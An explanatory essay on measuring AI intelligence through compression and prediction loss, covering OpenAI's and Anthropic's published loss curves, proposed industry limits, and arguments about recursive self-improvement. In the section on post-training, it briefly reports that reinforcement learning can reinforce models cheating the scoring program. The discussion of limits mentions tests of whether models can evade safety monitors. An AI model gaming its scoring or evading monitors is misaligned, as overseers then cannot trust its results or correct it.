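Exploration can reduce the harm that a bad choice of machine does to AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one possible environment at random, according to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if it were real. With enough exploration, an agent can come close to the best possible behaviour on average over time, whichever machine it uses. Leike and Hutter caution that the agent may have to take actions that it expects to have extremely bad results.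 An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where even the best possible behaviour achieves little. Exploration changes only the agent, so the agent's score still depends on the machine used for the measurement.

### Uncomputable scores and running costs

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, because the formula contains Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no set of tests can rule out every pattern. If they defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, someone could design a patterned sequence that passes them all. For practical testing, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Kt, as the 1998 test did.

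Hibbard's scores are also uncomputable, and Alexander and Hibbard prove that no procedure can compare the scores of every pair of predictors. For any program, one can build a predictor that guesses 1 until the program halts and then switches to a much better method. This predictor outranks one that always guesses 1 only if the program eventually halts. A procedure that could compare any two predictors could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. Some predictors can still be compared, as the example with one-state evaders shows.

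Neither measure accounts for the computing resources an agent uses. An agent that takes a billion years to choose each action scores the same as one that makes the same choices in a second. Legg and Hutter defend this because they consider efficiency important but separate from intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. The rat example is a good argument against dividing intelligence by resources, but a weaker one against setting a time limit, since an agent that never answers in time achieves no goals.

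*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) therefore counts time for both sides. The time an environment takes to respond raises its complexity, though program length still counts exponentially more than time. An agent can either have unlimited time and lose points for using it, or have a fixed total amount of time. Hibbard mentions Tyler's online matching-pennies tournaments, which similarly limit how much computing each program may use. These versions can rank real programs, but the ranking may change with the limit, because the agent that does best with little time may not do best with more.

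### Improvement below a fixed ceiling

A successor is more intelligent on Legg and Hutter's measure if it earns a higher weighted reward, and on Hibbard's if it learns a harder class of sequences. The two measures can rank the same successor differently. On Legg and Hutter's, mastering a 100-bit environment adds at most 2 to the power −100 to the score. If the successor also lost a thousandth of its reward in a 10-bit environment, its score would fall by about 2 to the power −20, and it would rank below its predecessor. On Hibbard's measure, the gain could raise the successor's level, and the loss would not matter if it came only from early mistakes.

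Universal intelligence has a maximum, unlike Hibbard's levels, which have no upper limit. When the measure and AIXI use the same reference machine, no agent can score higher than AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that no computable agent can equal AIXI's score, but that computable agents can come arbitrarily close. When rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, an agent can come this close by using a table of what AIXI would do in the first *k* rounds, for a large enough *k*. If the environment can send four different signals in each round, a table for 100 rounds has more than 10⁶⁰ entries. Such a table exists for every *k*, but no single program can compute the right entries for all of them. An agent with a large enough table would score higher than any system people have built, even though it would learn nothing.

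## Prediction error as a measure of language models

Anyone who can see a language model's probabilities can calculate its loss on a chosen text, whereas no one can calculate an agent's universal intelligence. AI developers use natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), so a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, instead of 2 bits. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. Losses below use natural logarithms, except for a few given in bits.

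Calculating a loss is easy, but it is harder to show that a lower one means greater intelligence.

### Compressing text as a test of intelligence

In 1999 Matt Mahoney, who later asked for a working model of self-improvement, proposed text compression as a test for artificial intelligence. Suppose that *Q* is a conversation so far and *A* is a possible reply. A predictor that gives a probability to every text also gives one to every reply:

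$$P(A\mid Q)=\frac{P(QA)}{P(Q)}$$

If the probabilities a language model gives to possible replies match how often people would give them, a machine can pick replies at random in those proportions. It then passes the imitation game, because an interrogator has no way to tell it from a person. Mahoney argued that predicting text as well as a person does requires the same knowledge as passing the game, including grammar, facts and common sense.

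Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has illustrated the idea with a detective novel. On the last page the detective names the culprit, and a reader who has followed the clues can predict the name better than one who only knows how such novels usually sound. Predicting a text can also require more ability than writing it did. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. Multiplying is easy, but a predictor that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes well. Prediction error can therefore measure ability above human level, even when people wrote all the text.

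Mahoney also had a human score for comparison. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked people to guess English text letter by letter. He estimated from the number of guesses they needed that a predictor as good as a person would use between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The best compressors of the 1990s used close to 2 bits.

Marcus Hutter turned the idea into a competition in 2006. The Hutter Prize rewards better compression of a fixed extract from Wikipedia, which was 100 million characters long at first and has been a billion since 2020. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so nobody can win by storing the text inside the program. Each record is therefore an upper bound on the extract's Kolmogorov complexity. A winning entry in 2024 reached about 111 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per character. That is within the range Shannon estimated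 for people, but the program cannot hold a conversation. The comparison is inexact because Wikipedia's raw files contain many formatting codes and repetitive articles, which are easier to predict than the prose Shannon used. Still, the result casts doubt on whether human-level prediction is a sign of human-level understanding.

### Why small models predict better than people

In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared people with language models at predicting the next token. In one experiment, 60 people read extracts from web pages and guessed the next token. They were right about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3 on the same text. A model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3 did better than almost all of them. In another experiment, people saw the true next token beside an alternative and said how likely each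 was. The researchers used these answers to estimate people's perplexity, which was also worse than that of a small version of GPT-3.

That small model predicted tokens better than people did, but it was much worse than they were at reasoning or holding a conversation. This is partly because people seldom practice guessing tokens, while pretraining consists of nothing else. People also know many things that they cannot easily turn into probabilities. A more basic reason is that loss counts every token equally. Most tokens are routine, such as the end of a common phrase, and a model lowers its loss a little on each by knowing exactly how common the phrase is. In Sutskever's example, the culprit is named only once. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a predictor that solves the case lowers its loss on that token by ln 8, or about 2.1. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, the reduction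 is 0.00002.

Mahoney's formula survives these experiments, but his threshold does not. The formula requires the machine's probabilities to match the frequencies of human text, which is much stricter than predicting as well as a human guesser. The loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss}=H+D$$

*H* is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because writers could have continued in more than one way. *D* is the model's excess over that. Suppose that a judge reads one conversation that is equally likely to involve a person or the machine, and that the excess adds up to *D*ₜ over the whole conversation. A standard inequality limits the judge's chance of being right:

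$$P(\text{correct})\le\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{D_t}{2}}$$

To keep the judge's accuracy at or below 55 per cent, the total excess must be no more than 0.02, or 0.00004 per token in a conversation of 500 tokens. Human judges notice only some of the differences, so a machine can pass with a much larger excess, as GPT-4.5 almost certainly did.

Loss is a better guide for comparing models with each other. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, could compress images and speech better than standard programs designed for them. They didn't count the size of the model itself, which at about 140 gigabytes is far too large to win the Hutter Prize. In 2024 Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public models on 12 benchmarks and found a correlation of about −0.95 between a model's average score and the bits per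 character it needed to store text. However, they mostly tested models straight after pretraining.

### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the company's results on held-out internal code for models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The losses in the following table are his, and the other columns are calculated from them. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

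| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that solved open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next expected leap | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

A rise from 37 to 47 per cent seems small next to the change in what the models could do. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) describes models that first conversed fluently, then reached expert level in cybersecurity, and then produced results on open problems in mathematics.

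Pachocki uses loss mainly because he sees pretraining as the source of the intelligence that other methods harness, and so thinks progress in compression explains much of the progress elsewhere. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up well as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus pointed out on the day the figures appeared that loss has an advantage over training compute as a basis for limits, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing. Kaplan acknowledges that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so they could anticipate trouble before post-training begins.

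Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", but did not say where the first limit should be. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models' behaviour well enough and had better tools for monitoring them, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He also called for common ways of testing models and checking rival companies' safety claims.

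He acknowledged some of the measure's weaknesses, including the small size of OpenAI's held-out set. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he also wrote that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Perplexity therefore does not reflect a model's ability to solve a hard problem by writing pages of working.

He forecasts that "further transformative capabilities" will appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, and he thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. The first forecast extends a pattern in past models, but there is no theory of which abilities appear at which loss. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. This is a serious problem for setting a limit, which has to be done in advance. A developer whose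 model had a loss of 0.80 would have known that something might change by 0.76, but not that the change would be in mathematics.

On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief points out that they named no outside body to verify compliance.

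Pachocki's measure, prediction error, does not directly show how far a model is from human ability. Small models already predicted text better than people by 2022, long before any model exceeded people at most useful work. Researchers would need other tests to establish how far a model with a loss of 0.70 exceeds human ability, and they would have to repeat those tests as post-training improves because the answer would change.

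### Different abilities at the same loss

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. His best evidence is that models with similar losses scored differently on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) give the same figures.

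| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss, which can't be compared with the OpenAI models' losses because each company uses its own code to measure loss. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which went through much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o, scored 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o through better pretraining, which lowered its loss by 0.028. At that rate, matching o3's gain through pretraining would have required lowering the loss by about 0.06. Two models are too few to give a reliable rate, but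 the comparison gives an idea of how much reinforcement learning contributed.

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A well-pretrained model will be at least moderately capable, but post-training can make it much more capable.

Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Anyone who relied on loss would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped becoming more intelligent, even though users noticed large improvements and benchmark scores rose sharply.

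The opposite mismatch followed in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but capability indexes stayed close to their earlier trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis, published by METR researchers on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Benchmarks reward that skill because they let a model write at length before answering, but loss does not measure it.

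Kaplan also objects that limiting only pretraining could encourage developers to build smaller pretrained models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so it can strengthen cheating that the scoring program misses. According to Lorica, Kaplan also worries that developers could use the time below the limit to find better ways of training. Progress might then resume abruptly when the limit rose.

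These arguments are strong against a limit on loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which mentioned other measurements from the start, although he did not say which ones or how to combine them. Kaplan would combine a capability index measured after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, since they would otherwise have no access to unreleased models.

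Faisal connects this to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers should wait a fixed number of days before using a new model for AI research if it advances the frontier. Even with a fixed waiting period, someone has to decide which models advance the frontier, and the result depends on the measure used. GPT-4.5 advanced it by loss but not by the capability index, and the reverse was true of o3.

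### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how quickly models would keep improving if their loss stopped falling. He used 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured the loss of each pretrained base model himself, took the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fitted the equation

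$$\text{index}=a-b\cdot\text{loss}+c\cdot\text{release date}$$

The coefficient *c* is the number of points that models gain per year when their base models have the same loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. About 52 per cent of their progress (35 to 75 per cent) would therefore have happened without any fall in loss. In the equation, loss and release date together account for 90 per cent of the variation in index scores.

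Ivanov infers that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models, though he is not sure that it does. His estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move researchers and chips into post-training, which could raise the gain above 6.9 points a year. But makers of open-weight models often train them on the answers of stronger closed models. Part of the annual gain may come from this practice, and that part would shrink if the closed models slowed down too. The release date is also a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including how long models reason before answering.

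Even so, this is the most direct evidence in the dispute, and it supports parts of both positions. Loss accounts for much of the difference between models, but a developer that can no longer reduce loss can still improve its models at about half the speed.

### Making a loss look worse

For years developers had reason to want a low loss, which is hard to fake on text the model has never seen. A cap would give them a reason to want a high one, and a high loss is easy to produce. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that has one, even though the model could be arbitrarily capable.

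A subtler trick is to use software that halves all of the model's probabilities and assigns the remaining half to a token that never occurs. This adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.76 would appear to have a loss of 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5. Anyone using the model could recover the original probabilities by discarding the dummy token and doubling the rest.

Inspectors would catch that method quickly, but others look like ordinary engineering. Kaplan warns that developers can change the measured prediction error by how they organise training and format the evaluation, as oaoage reports. For example, a company could leave most code out of pretraining and teach programming afterwards. The pretrained model would have a high loss on code, although the finished model would program well. An inspector with access to the pretrained model could briefly train it on similar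 code and see how quickly the loss fell. Outsiders could not do this with the released product, because post-training has already changed its probabilities.

### Tokenizers, test code and the shape of the curve

Comparing losses fairly is difficult even when nobody cheats, because the loss per token depends on how large the tokens are. Their size depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If two models both have a total penalty of 225 on the same page, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 225, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. The second model looks worse, although both would compress the page to the same size.

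OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced 5 per cent fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and the published losses would understate OpenAI's progress in 2024. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem. Ivanov corrected for tokenizers before comparing his models.

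The choice of text matters more. OpenAI's private code is unlikely to leak into training data, but no other company can use it, and losses on different codebases have no common scale. The same model will have a lower loss on a codebase full of repetitive configuration files than on one full of unusual algorithms. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves. Mowshowitz considers that good enough for a start, since the path within one family of models matters most at first. A shared limit would require a shared text or a way to convert between scales.

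Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's curve and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this bend may be an artefact of measurement. If recent models trained on much more code than earlier ones, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text, and general ability might not have accelerated in the same way.

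Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all published after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. But each collection combined three datasets, whereas OpenAI used a single source, and the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. Because Ivanov's models came from several developers, we also can't use his data to rule out that one company changed its mix of training data in early 2026.

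The small size of OpenAI's test set is a less likely cause. If it has 100,000 tokens and the penalty per token has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of a model's loss would be about 0.006, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens are related. Much of that error would cancel when two models are compared on the same text. Chance could obscure the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could hardly produce the fall to 0.76.

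The bend may also be real and have an ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once in the model it released around March 2026. If so, the curve bends when OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, although the ideas behind the improvement arrived more gradually.

### The unknown floor

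Loss cannot fall to zero on real text, because some of the text is unpredictable. Code, for example, contains variable names that programmers chose, and passwords and identification numbers that a computer generated at random. A random hexadecimal digit has 16 equally likely values, so any predictor's average loss on it is at least ln 16, or about 2.8. This unavoidable loss is *H* in the formula above, and nobody knows how large it is for OpenAI's code.

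Researchers can estimate a floor by extrapolation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes and fitted the formula

$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{T^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *T* is the number of training tokens. Both fractions shrink towards zero as the model and its training data grow, leaving *E*, which they estimated at 1.69 for their mixture of text. That estimate applies only to models built and trained like theirs, and a better design might reach a lower loss. It is also a poor guide to the loss on other texts, since OpenAI's losses on code are all well below it.

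The floor affects how much progress a given fall in loss represents. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.23 from GPT-3.5 to the model that solved open mathematical problems. If the floor is 0.30, the loss above the floor fell by a third, from 0.69 to 0.46. If the floor is 0.60, it fell by almost 60 per cent, from 0.39 to 0.16. If the floor is above 0.70, no model can reach the range where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities.

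A model whose loss is close to the lowest possible may still have much to learn. Suppose a codebase of a million tokens contains ten bugs that only an exceptional engineer could foresee, and each fix depends on one token. If a later model raised its probability for those ten tokens from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, its loss on each would fall by about 4.6 nats. Its average loss per token across the codebase would fall by about 0.00005 nats, which is less than the rounding error in the published figures.

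## Whether a program can write a more intelligent program

Every argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that an AI system can produce a successor more intelligent than itself. One of Mahoney's 2008 objections, a three-step argument, would rule this out on mathematical grounds alone, however advanced the system.

1. A program that runs without input cannot output a program much more complex than itself, where complexity means Kolmogorov complexity.
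2. A program that predicts better than another must be more complex than it.
3. Therefore, no program that runs without input can write a much better predictor than itself.

The claim about output is a theorem. The claim about prediction is false in general, although a narrower version of it is true.

### The limit on what a program can output

Suppose that a 5,000-bit program *p* runs without input, prints the code of another program *q* and stops. Then *p* is itself a program that prints *q*, so the complexity of *q* is at most 5,000 bits. If *p* contains padding, the limit is tighter. Take the shortest program that prints the code of *p*, and add an instruction to run whatever it prints. The combination also prints *q*, so

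$$K(q)\le K(p)+c$$

where *c* is the length of the added instruction, which is the same for every *p* and *q*.

Without the constant, the claim would be false. Peter de Blanc showed this a week after Mahoney posted his question, by describing a machine that outputs a copy of itself with its model number raised by one. This produces an endless line of different machines. Let *K* be the complexity of machine 1. Only finitely many machines have a complexity of *K* or less, so some machine in the line must have a complexity greater than *K*. If machine *N* is the first such machine, then machine *N* − 1 has a complexity of at most *K* and has produced a machine more complex than itself.

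The gain is tiny, however. To print machine *n*, a program needs only the code of machine 1, the number *n* and an instruction to repeat the copying until it reaches that number. The same method works for any line of programs in which each prints the next:

$$K(p_n)\le K(p_1)+\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n+c$$

Writing *n* in binary takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the next term counts the extra bits needed to mark where the number ends. Apart from the constant, a million generations can add about 29 bits and a billion about 40. Adding 1,000 bits would take more than 10²⁹⁰ generations.

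Thomas McCabe, replying on the same mailing list, accepted the counterexample but thought both sides were discussing the wrong quantity. He pointed out that a billion PCs are probably not much more complex than one PC but can do far more. John von Neumann had something closer to ability in mind when he wrote, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, that machines above a critical size could build machines more complex than themselves. The theorem contradicts him only if complexity means the length of the shortest description.

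### Mahoney's improving sequences

Mahoney's September 2008 draft paper, *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*, defines self-improvement for programs that receive no outside information. In Yampolskiy's account, a goal is a function *G* that gives every number a score. A program *P* takes a time limit *t* as input, and *P*(*t*) is the number it has printed after *t* steps, or 0 if it has not finished. *P* has the goal *G* if, from some point on, more time never lowers the score of *P*(*t*) and that score never reaches a maximum.

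Roughly speaking, *Q* improves on *P* if both have the same goal and *Q* scores higher in the same time. An improving sequence is an endless series of programs in which each improves on the one before. A program is recursively self-improving if it starts such a sequence and every program in the sequence prints the next one when given the special input −1.

Mahoney described his own working example as rather trivial, and very simple programs can meet these conditions. Suppose the score of a number is the number itself, the goal that Reddy (2020) uses with Mahoney's definition in *Artificial Superintelligence*. Let program number *i* print *t* + *i*, except when its input is −1, when it prints a copy of itself with *i* raised by one. With a limit of *t* = 1,000 steps, program 1 prints 1,001, program 2 prints 1,002 and program 100 prints 1,100. Each generation scores higher than the last, but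 only because de Blanc's model number now counts towards the score. Reddy also gives a more interesting example, a program that searches for large primes and tests whether changes to its own code help it find larger ones.

Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, objected that self-rewriting programs are an illusion, because computers do not fundamentally distinguish programs from data. Mahoney agreed that his own definitions did not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from an ordinary program whose output improves with more time. He still wanted to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that use no information beyond what they had at the start. That would exclude machine learning, schooling and evolution, but include books on how to write books.

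Mahoney also proved that the complexity of the *n*th program in such a sequence grows no faster than log *n*. Yampolskiy concludes that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice. This holds for facts that the first program neither contains nor can work out, but not for skill, unless a more skilful program has to be more complex.

### Whether better predictors must be more complex

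In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that a closed system without a source of true randomness cannot raise its own complexity, but argued that it need not do so to become more intelligent. Random data are as complex as data can be, so a program can become more complex by storing a million coin tosses without getting better at anything.

A better predictor can also be simpler. Suppose a program predicts the height of a ball thrown on the Moon. It stores 20 exact measurements, taken one second apart, and draws straight lines between them. At 32 bits each, the measurements take up 640 bits. Halfway between consecutive measurements, the prediction is about 20 centimetres too low. Without new data, the program could write a successor that stores only the three numbers defining the parabola through these points. The successor would store 96 bits, make almost no error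 and also predict the ball's height after the last measurement.

The belief that better prediction requires more complexity draws on results such as Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of about *n*. Yudkowsky discusses a similar result about programs that determine whether other programs halt. Both results give the minimum complexity for an ability, but a program can have that complexity and lack the ability. Yudkowsky would be astonished if a Turing machine with 500 states could solve the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states. If most programs are this far below what their complexity allows, they could improve a lot without becoming more complex.

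He also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates an entire universe, in which life evolves and civilisations spread between galaxies. The whole simulation is only about as complex as the program, and so much less complex than the person who wrote it, but its inhabitants could be far better at mathematics than any human. (A single inhabitant would be more complex than the whole universe, because describing that one mind would also require specifying where to find it.) Nobody could run such a program, and its length is a guess. Still, life on Earth evolved under what seem to be short physical laws, so it is plausible that a simple process can produce intelligence.

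Yudkowsky grants that closed systems have a limit. For example, they should never be able to work out the 100th busy beaver number, which is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with 100 states can take before it halts. But this limit is so far above human mathematics that it gives little reason to expect self-improvement to stop early.

In later online discussions, defenders of the argument repaired it by assuming that the original program is the shortest one that predicts as well as it does. Suppose a loss of 1.0 requires at least 1,000 bits and a loss of 0.9 at least 2,000. If the constant *c* is small, a 1,000-bit program with a loss of 1.0 cannot write one with a loss of 0.9. The repaired argument is valid, but its assumption is very unlikely to be true of a real system. No general procedure can find the shortest program, and programmers don't come close to writing it. If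 the original program has the same loss but a complexity of 5,000 bits, the theorem no longer rules out that it could write the better one.

Legg's theorem sets a firm limit on how many kinds of sequence a successor can learn. A closed program with a complexity of 1,000 bits cannot write a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 2,000 bits, again if the constants are small. But an AI system has to predict only one world. Legg's proof relies on a sequence in which every term differs from the predictor's prediction. A rival with a copy of the predictor could produce such a sequence, but the motions of tides and planets do not. A successor can therefore become much better at predicting its own world without learning a larger class of sequences.

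### AlphaZero and running time

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, is an example of a short program producing a much better player without outside data. Its developers gave it the rules and a method of learning. It started with random weights, and training adjusted its neural network to predict the winner of each game and the moves that a deeper search selected. It played about 44 million games of chess in training.

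The same code produces a player trained on one game and a player trained on 44 million. Only the number of games changes, and it can be written in 26 bits. If the program's random choices come from a fixed formula, the two players therefore have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity. But the first plays almost at random, while the second beat the strongest chess program of its day. The second is also much better at predicting who will win, so better prediction did not require more complexity.

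Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it does not distinguish the trained player from the short program that would produce it after 44 million games. The difference matters to someone who wants to play a game now, because the short program would have to play those 44 million games first.

An argument that Yampolskiy presents as a proof by contradiction also fails once running time is considered. Suppose that a program cannot solve a certain problem but rewrites itself into one that can. Since the original program did the rewriting, it could solve the problem after all. Yudkowsky compares this reasoning to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. The contradiction disappears with a time limit, because a program that cannot solve a problem in one hour might spend nine hours writing a successor that needs only one hour per problem.

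AlphaZero is only a partial example of recursive self-improvement. Each improved network plays better games for training the next one, but the learning method stays as people wrote it. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because the rules alone determine which moves win.

### What a learner with limited computing can find

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, start from the same puzzle. AlphaZero's network stores megabytes of what it learned, but standard information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, since everything followed from short rules. They propose a measure that depends on the learner's computing. For a data source *X* and a time limit *T*, consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data within *T* steps, and choose the one that minimises

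$$|P|+\text{average of }\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}$$

Among programs that run within a given time limit, the winning program is the one with the smallest sum of its length and its expected total loss, both in bits. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, which is the amount of structure that a learner with that much time can use. Its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy, which is the part that still looks random to the learner.

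Suppose three programs meet the time limit. The first is 10 bits long and has a loss of 1,000, the second is 200 bits long with a loss of 600, and the third is 900 bits long with a loss of 500. Their totals are 1,010, 800 and 1,400. The second total is the lowest, so the epiplexity is 200 bits and the entropy is 600. If a longer time limit allows a 300-bit program with a loss of 300, the lowest total becomes 600. The epiplexity then rises to 300 bits and the entropy falls to 300, although the data are the same.

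With enough running time, a short program can produce data that look completely random. For example, a pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. These bits have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the seed and the generator are enough to reproduce them. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, a learner without the time to try every seed would find almost no structure in them.

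A short program can also produce structure that takes a long time to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. Each rule fits in 8 bits. Given a random row of 64 cells, a model had to predict the row 48 steps later. The models quickly learned the simple pattern that rule 15 produces, but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as they found more structure.

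A learner may need a longer program than the one that generated the data. A model with enough computing can predict rule 54 by applying the rule over and over, but a model with less has to learn which moving patterns appear and what happens when they collide. Finzi and colleagues found that models learned more of this structure as their computing increased, up to a threshold. Above that threshold, a model that worked through the steps one by one did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly.

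When time is limited, better prediction often requires a longer program, so the second step of the impossibility argument becomes more plausible. But the first step no longer holds in the form the argument needs, because a short program that runs for long enough can produce much more usable structure than its own code contains. Finzi and colleagues think this increase probably has no fixed bound, but they have proved only a much weaker result, which is that, under cryptographic assumptions, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length.

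Epiplexity can be estimated from a training run by adding up how far the loss on each token was above its final value. If the loss is 4 bits per token for the first thousand tokens, 3 for the next thousand and 2 from then on, the estimate is 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 bits. But a model that learns more structure does not always reach a lower loss. When Finzi and colleagues put the final position of each chess game before its moves instead of after them, models ended training with a higher loss but had learned more structure, and they were later better at judging which side had the advantage. On other tasks the extra structure might be useless, so epiplexity is not a measure of intelligence either.

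### What data add

If a program *p* reads some data *d* before it writes its successor *q*, the limit on output becomes

$$K(q)\le K(p)+K(d)+c$$

A million-bit program that reads a gigabyte (8 billion bits) of incompressible data can write a successor with a complexity of about 8.001 billion bits. McCabe noted that the original limit is irrelevant to any real device because such a device receives very complex input.

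Some facts can only be learned from data. If someone tosses a coin in another room, a program cannot work out how it landed without further information, and neither can any successor it writes.

Other information is already in a system's data but takes work to extract. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) gives the example of a list with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. A list of 1,024 places contains 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. A program with time to check 512 places finds the 1 half of the time. The other half of the time, 512 places remain, which leaves 9 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty left is therefore 4.5 bits, so the program gains 5.5 bits on average. A faster successor could check every place and gain all 10 bits from the same list. There is far more room for this kind of gain in mathematics, because a system that knows the axioms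 has proved only a tiny fraction of what follows from them.

### Models trained on their own output

The best current reason for doubting that a program can write a more intelligent one comes from how language models learn. In an earlier version of his paper, Zenil argued that models must degenerate as the share of outside data in their training approaches zero. He now considers that claim too strong and has replaced it with narrower results.

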